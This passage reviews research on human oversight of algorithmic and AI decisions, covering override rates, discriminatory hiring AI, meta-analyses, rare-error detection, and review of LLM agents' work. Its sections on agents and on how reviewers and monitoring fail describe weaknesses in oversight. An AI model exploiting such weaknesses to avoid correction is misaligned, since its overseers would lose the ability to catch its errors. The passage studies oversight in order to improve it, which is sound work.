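Both services made overriding inconvenient, so inconvenience alone doesn't explain the difference. Polish advisers had to type a justification, and their names stayed in a log that the ministry could inspect. Call workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory screen-in, which might seem a bigger obstacle, but it also meant that someone else shared responsibility for the decision. They could investigate a family with a low score without asking anyone, which may be one reason why they coped so well with scores that were too low.

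Lack of time was clearly a problem in Poland. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that call workers in Pennsylvania had time to inspect the original data, but don't report how many minutes the workers spent on each case, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference between the two places is due to time.

The effect of feedback is also uncertain. An investigation in Allegheny County produces a result that call workers could learn from, but the study doesn't establish whether they heard about it. Polish advisers could easily have received misleading feedback. If someone in profile III got no help and remained unemployed, the software's judgement would seem correct, even if a training course would have led to a job.

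The purpose of the software may have mattered as much as any of these. The Polish ministry wanted more uniform decisions and reported as an achievement that decisions now varied less between employees, so advisers had reason to think that an override went against the aim of the reform. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish scheme, likewise concludes that how well staff can oversee such a system depends on policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as the limits of human attention that laboratory studies usually examine.

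These two cases can't show which difference caused the gap in override rates, because the services differed in all these respects, as well as in country and task. The Polish ministry could have tested one explanation by dropping the requirement for a written justification in randomly chosen job centres and comparing override rates. It would also have needed a way to judge whether any additional overrides were good ones.

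### When a high override rate is a warning

As in the hiring example, the override rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes the call workers corrected. Suppose that a fifth of the mandatory labels were wrong (an invented share), meaning that the tool would not have given them with correct data. Out of 100 labelled cases, workers would then have rejected about 9 of the 20 wrong labels and 25 of the 80 right ones. Nearly three quarters of their overrides would have rejected right labels.

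Those 25 overrides could still be sound decisions, for example if the county had recently investigated the family. They could also mean the model is poor at identifying cases that need an investigation, the county had run out of investigators, or workers applied different standards.

Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This difference helped widen the racial gap in detention after the state introduced the ratings.

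Staff may have a good reason to depart from even a perfect prediction. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), a study of job placement programmes, points out that the people most likely to stay unemployed aren't necessarily those who benefit most from a programme. An adviser who gives a place to someone at lower risk of staying unemployed may be using it better, or may just be picking an easy client.

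A service can tell some of these explanations apart by having staff record whether they departed from the score because of wrong data, new information, a recent investigation or a lack of capacity. It can also check for inconsistent standards by comparing two workers' separate decisions on the same cases, as with the air-passenger hits.

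## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

The Polish and Pennsylvania services differed in too many ways to show what makes a review work. In an experiment, researchers can change one condition at a time. They also know the right answers, so they can count the errors that reviewers miss.

### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. The researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Another 528 people played the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to, knowing the applicants'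 gender, age, nationality, education, income and "interview score", which came from a questionnaire. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

A group of 460 professionals decided without AI. Another 477 got recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The remaining 474 got recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told both AI groups whether relying on their system could lead them to discriminate.

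Professionals were no more sceptical of the generic AI than of the fair one, and they rated the two as equally fair. They didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and tossing a coin would have given 50%. They would have earned more by following the AI:

| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
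| Points repaid on a 100-point loan by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals picked applicants about as well as random selection would have, and neither system improved their choices. The table may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test it on.

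The effects on discrimination were small but measurable. Without AI, professionals chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. They also gave applicants from their own country an advantage of about 3.5 percentage points. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German professionals still preferred German applicants. With the generic AI, professionals chose Italian applicants less often.

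The generic AI's effect on women is less clear. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* states that the AI turned the bias against men into a bias against women, but the detailed results in the full report describe a smaller bias against men overall and a reversal only among male professionals.

The professionals mostly ignored the AI, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion, so these results don't fit automation bias. The professionals were close to guessing, and the AI's preferences still shifted their choices. An employer who looked only at the log might have mistaken this for independent review, because they departed from the AI's clearest recommendations 45% of the time. Asking them wouldn't have helped either, because those who said they relied on the AI weren't more likely to follow it.

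EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that professionals often put company interests before fairness. The finding comes from interviews with 13 volunteers after the experiment, so it can't show how common the attitude is. It still suggests that some reviewers may not meet the EDPS's condition that they should want to prevent harm. A recruiter who sees herself as her employer's representative may notice that the software disadvantages Italians and still leave its ranking alone.

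### Better than a person alone, or better than the AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people using AI with both people alone and AI alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary. For example, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than roughly 74% of people without it.

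| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
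| The same, where the AI beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first two rows measure different things. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, so the AI helped them a lot. But the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so having a person make the final decision would add 40 errors per 1,000 reviews.

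A benefits office that wants to know whether software helps its caseworkers should compare their results with and without it. To claim that its caseworkers protect people from the software's mistakes, the office has to compare the reviewed results with what the software would have done alone. An improvement over the caseworkers' results without the software is not evidence for that claim.

Even the second comparison can mislead if it counts all errors equally. Suppose the 270 errors were 135 false alerts and 135 missed cases, and the reviewer removed 60 false alerts but caused 100 more missed cases. The total would rise to 310 errors. But if each false alert does 9 units of harm and each missed case does 1, total harm would fall from 1,350 to 910, so the process would be better with the reviewer even though it made more errors.

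People added most where they were good at the task. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Before introducing a review, an organisation could compare its staff with the software by having each judge the same few hundred old cases separately. If the staff do much worse, letting them override the software will probably add errors unless they have information that it lacks.

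*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. However, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up by members of the same team, again finds that people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35), but better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person improved on the AI.

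### When errors are rare

Reviewers find it harder to catch something they seldom see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

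The radiologists in the second session knew they were taking part in a test, which may explain some of the improvement. But the result also fits the idea that reviewers have a threshold of their own, which tends to rise when problems are rare. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person decides whether the available cues are strong enough to indicate a problem. Raising the threshold when problems are rare is sensible if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but not if missing a cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second look.

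The same effect would make it harder to supervise an AI system as it improves. Suppose reviewers miss 12% of errors when 300 out of 1,000 outputs are wrong and 30% when only 30 are wrong. They would let through 36 errors from the worse system and 9 from the better one, so the better system is still preferable. But at 6 minutes per output, reviewers would spend about 23 minutes for each error they catch with the worse system and nearly five hours with the better one, a difference that a manager looking for savings would quickly notice.

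### When wrong advice comes with reasons

Giving reviewers the reasons for an output is meant to help them find mistakes. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested this with 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants. Each clinician chose a drug for 17 invented patients. They had no recommendation in five cases, a good one in eight and a bad one in four. One bad recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Experts had rated each drug 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst) for each patient.

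The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with good advice and 0.299 with bad advice. The gain from good advice could have been due to chance, but the drop from bad advice was statistically significant. They were about equally confident in all three situations.

When the advice was bad, the average score depended on what came with it:

| Explanation shown with bad advice | Average score |
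|---|---|
| None | 0.298 |
| An empty one, saying only that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history that supposedly led to the advice | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb from experts about the relevant symptoms | 0.327 |

Clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation was explained with four facts from the patient's history. These facts were easy to check and may have made the recommendation seem specific to the patient. This was the only kind of explanation with which clinicians did significantly worse than without advice. But the differences between the four kinds weren't significant, so the study gives reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that explanations make bad advice more persuasive.

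The clinicians also had little chance to learn when to trust the advice. The researchers told them that each recommendation came from a different model, and the clinicians never found out which choices had been right.

### When reviewers are short of time

The experimental evidence that hurried reviewers check less is mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI and with and without time pressure. The AI improved their estimates overall, but the researchers reported a 7% rate of experts giving up a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but when the advice was wrong, experts under pressure seemed to rely on it more heavily and made less accurate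 estimates.

With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested pressure on single images, whereas a caseworker with too many files is under pressure all day and can respond by not opening some.

Reviewers' workload depends partly on which system the organisation buys. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, that is a difference of 960 reviews, or 240 hours at 15 minutes each. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference, so the organisation should also ask how well each system can pick out the cases it is likely to get wrong.

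### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The evidence for the remedies in the EDPS's checklist varies a lot. One remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about the nutrition of meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its answer, some had to wait for the answer, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong answers than they were when the AI's answer and an explanation appeared straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

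An organisation that asks its staff which screen they prefer may well choose the one on which they catch fewer errors. Making their own estimate before seeing the advice doesn't fully protect reviewers either, since wrong advice led some of the pathology experts to abandon correct estimates.

The German breast screening study comes closest to a field test, because its software warned radiologists only after they had judged an examination to be normal. But the study didn't compare this with showing the warning before they made their judgment.

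### Confidence scores, training and feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that showed people the AI's confidence and those that didn't, and the same was true of explanations. A well-calibrated score might still help reviewers decide which outputs to check most carefully, since the scores in those experiments varied in quality and people may not have known how to use them. The EDPS's recommendation to show confidence scores is still reasonable, but an organisation shouldn't assume that they make its reviewers more accurate without testing it.

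General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be enough for someone to review its outputs well. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who said they were extremely familiar with it did so 5% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues also found that clinicians who rated themselves as more familiar tended to make worse choices and be more confident in them. The link was fairly weak and relied on self-reported familiarity, but it is a reason to doubt that an online AI course that might satisfy the AI Act's literacy duty would make a caseworker a good reviewer.

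Feedback on results is more promising. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions that showed participants the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

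Without feedback, people with AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.17). With feedback, they tended to do slightly better (g = 0.12), although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies that also showed explanations:

| | g, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
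| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Reviewers who learn the outcome can discover that a convincing explanation often comes with a wrong answer. The antidepressant study provided explanations without feedback, so its results fit this pattern. But only 24 results come from conditions with both explanations and feedback. None of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

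Feedback is also much easier to provide in an experiment than at work. A benefits office can give its caseworker feedback only on files that somebody fully investigated. A recruiter never learns how a rejected candidate would have done the job. If she hears only about the people she let through, she may become more careful about accepting candidates without getting better at noticing the good ones the software rejected. The benefits office could give its caseworker more useful feedback by also fully investigating a random sample of cleared files.

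### Planted errors and second reviewers

Planted errors can provide feedback where real outcomes are missing, because the organisation knows the right answer in advance. They may also counteract reviewers' tendency to miss errors that are rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from overlooking rare objects in images, and most failed. A series of short practice sessions with many objects to find and immediate feedback did work. People then kept looking for weaker signs when the objects became rare again.

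Searching images in a laboratory is quite different from reading a claimant's file as a caseworker. The hospital study with the added mammograms shows that cases can be planted in real work, but it was designed to measure how many cancers radiologists missed. Neither study can show whether planted errors would keep reviewers of AI outputs attentive for months. An organisation could find out by planting errors for half of its reviewers and rechecking a random sample of real cases from both halves.

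The best field evidence for a second reviewer comes from double reading in breast screening. Applying it to office work is risky. The second radiologist often doesn't know what the first concluded, while two recruiters who see the same red label are much less independent. Radiologists also have similar training and read the same kind of image thousands of times a year.

The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that two German professionals would probably share a slight preference for German applicants, so one would be unlikely to correct the other. A German and an Italian would disagree more often, which could reveal a bias that neither would notice alone. However, the experiment didn't test pairs of reviewers, and the organisation would still need a good way to settle their disagreements.

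### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Reviewers of language models increasingly have to check a long series of actions instead of a single score. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 86 systems in use found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a screen that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. A company that measured only speed and satisfaction would have considered the new screen a success.

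In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't run the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, even though they found far more of the defects in some tasks than in others.

A log of how long a reviewer had a file open can reveal a careless review, but it would not have revealed a problem with this one, because the reviewers were working hard. The researchers suggest helping reviewers to recognise when the evidence in front of them can't support their conclusion. In the benefits office, the caseworker's screen could display the message "You have compared the claimant's bank statements but not the employer's records." However, someone would have to know in advance which evidence matters, and this is hardest for the new kinds of error that agents make.

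*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by looking only at finished work, and should supervise agents while they act. A supervisor could then stop a damaging action before it happens. But this requires constant attention to work that usually goes right, and the experiments on rare errors give little reason to expect that people can sustain it for a whole shift.

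### Green's case against oversight requirements

The experiments cast doubt on laws that rely on reviewers to make AI safe to use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. An earlier experiment he ran with Yiling Chen supports his conclusion. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, showing people a risk score for defendants widened the racial disparity in their decisions under some conditions.

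Green also argues that a human review requirement that doesn't work can do more harm than having none. Without a reviewer to point to, a public authority would have to defend the software itself. Once it has appointed one, it can introduce a system that would otherwise be unacceptable and assure the public that a person always makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the caseworker who missed the error gets the blame, and the managers who gave her 5 minutes per file and the company that sold the system can more easily avoid responsibility.

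He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an authority would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the authority would need approval through a democratic process.

For the benefits office, this would mean testing its caseworkers before the launch, with the time and screen they would have on the job. If they cleared only 30% of false alerts in 5 minutes, the office would have to give them more time, raise the threshold or drop the plan. Amsterdam tried its welfare model on real applications and abandoned it when the results were poor, so a public authority can run this kind of trial. It is harder for a small council that buys finished software and has two caseworkers.

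The proposal could protect a bad status quo. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose no better than chance without AI and favoured applicants from their own country. If an authority has to prove that its software and reviewers work well, but not that its current decisions do, it may keep the worse process simply because it is older. A fairer test would compare the proposed process with the existing one on the same cases. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring both the AI and the final decisions for bias.

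### What a reviewer can add

The best reply to Green is that most experiments leave out a reviewer's main advantage, which is access to information the AI lacks. In the hiring and lending study, the researchers deliberately gave the AI only information that the professionals could also see. A person who looks at the same six facts as a well-trained model can add little. But a real recruiter can phone a former employer, a caseworker can ask about the missing payslip, and the call workers in Pennsylvania could consult the original records.

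The professionals whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed made the same argument. They thought their strength was judging individual circumstances and qualities that are hard to put into numbers. People can easily be wrong about this, and can cite "individual circumstances" to justify favouring someone like themselves. But an experiment in which nobody can learn anything new about an applicant is a poor test of the claim.

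Human reviewers can also matter to the people affected for reasons other than accuracy. A driver who loses his account may want to tell someone what happened and get a reply that addresses it. He may accept a decision against him more easily if someone has listened, and a process that never lets him speak can wrong him even if its result is correct. Green's evidence about error rates doesn't refute this. But the argument only works if the reviewer can change the decision, because otherwise listening to the driver gives him false hope.

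Both reasons support letting the person affected provide new information before the decision takes effect, and giving each reviewer fewer cases so they have time to consider it. Neither supports having someone glance at thousands of scores on a dashboard. Researchers could test this kind of review by giving all reviewers the same AI recommendations but letting only half of them question the applicants. If those reviewers corrected many more of the AI's errors without adding new ones, the result would meet Green's demand for evidence for that kind of review.
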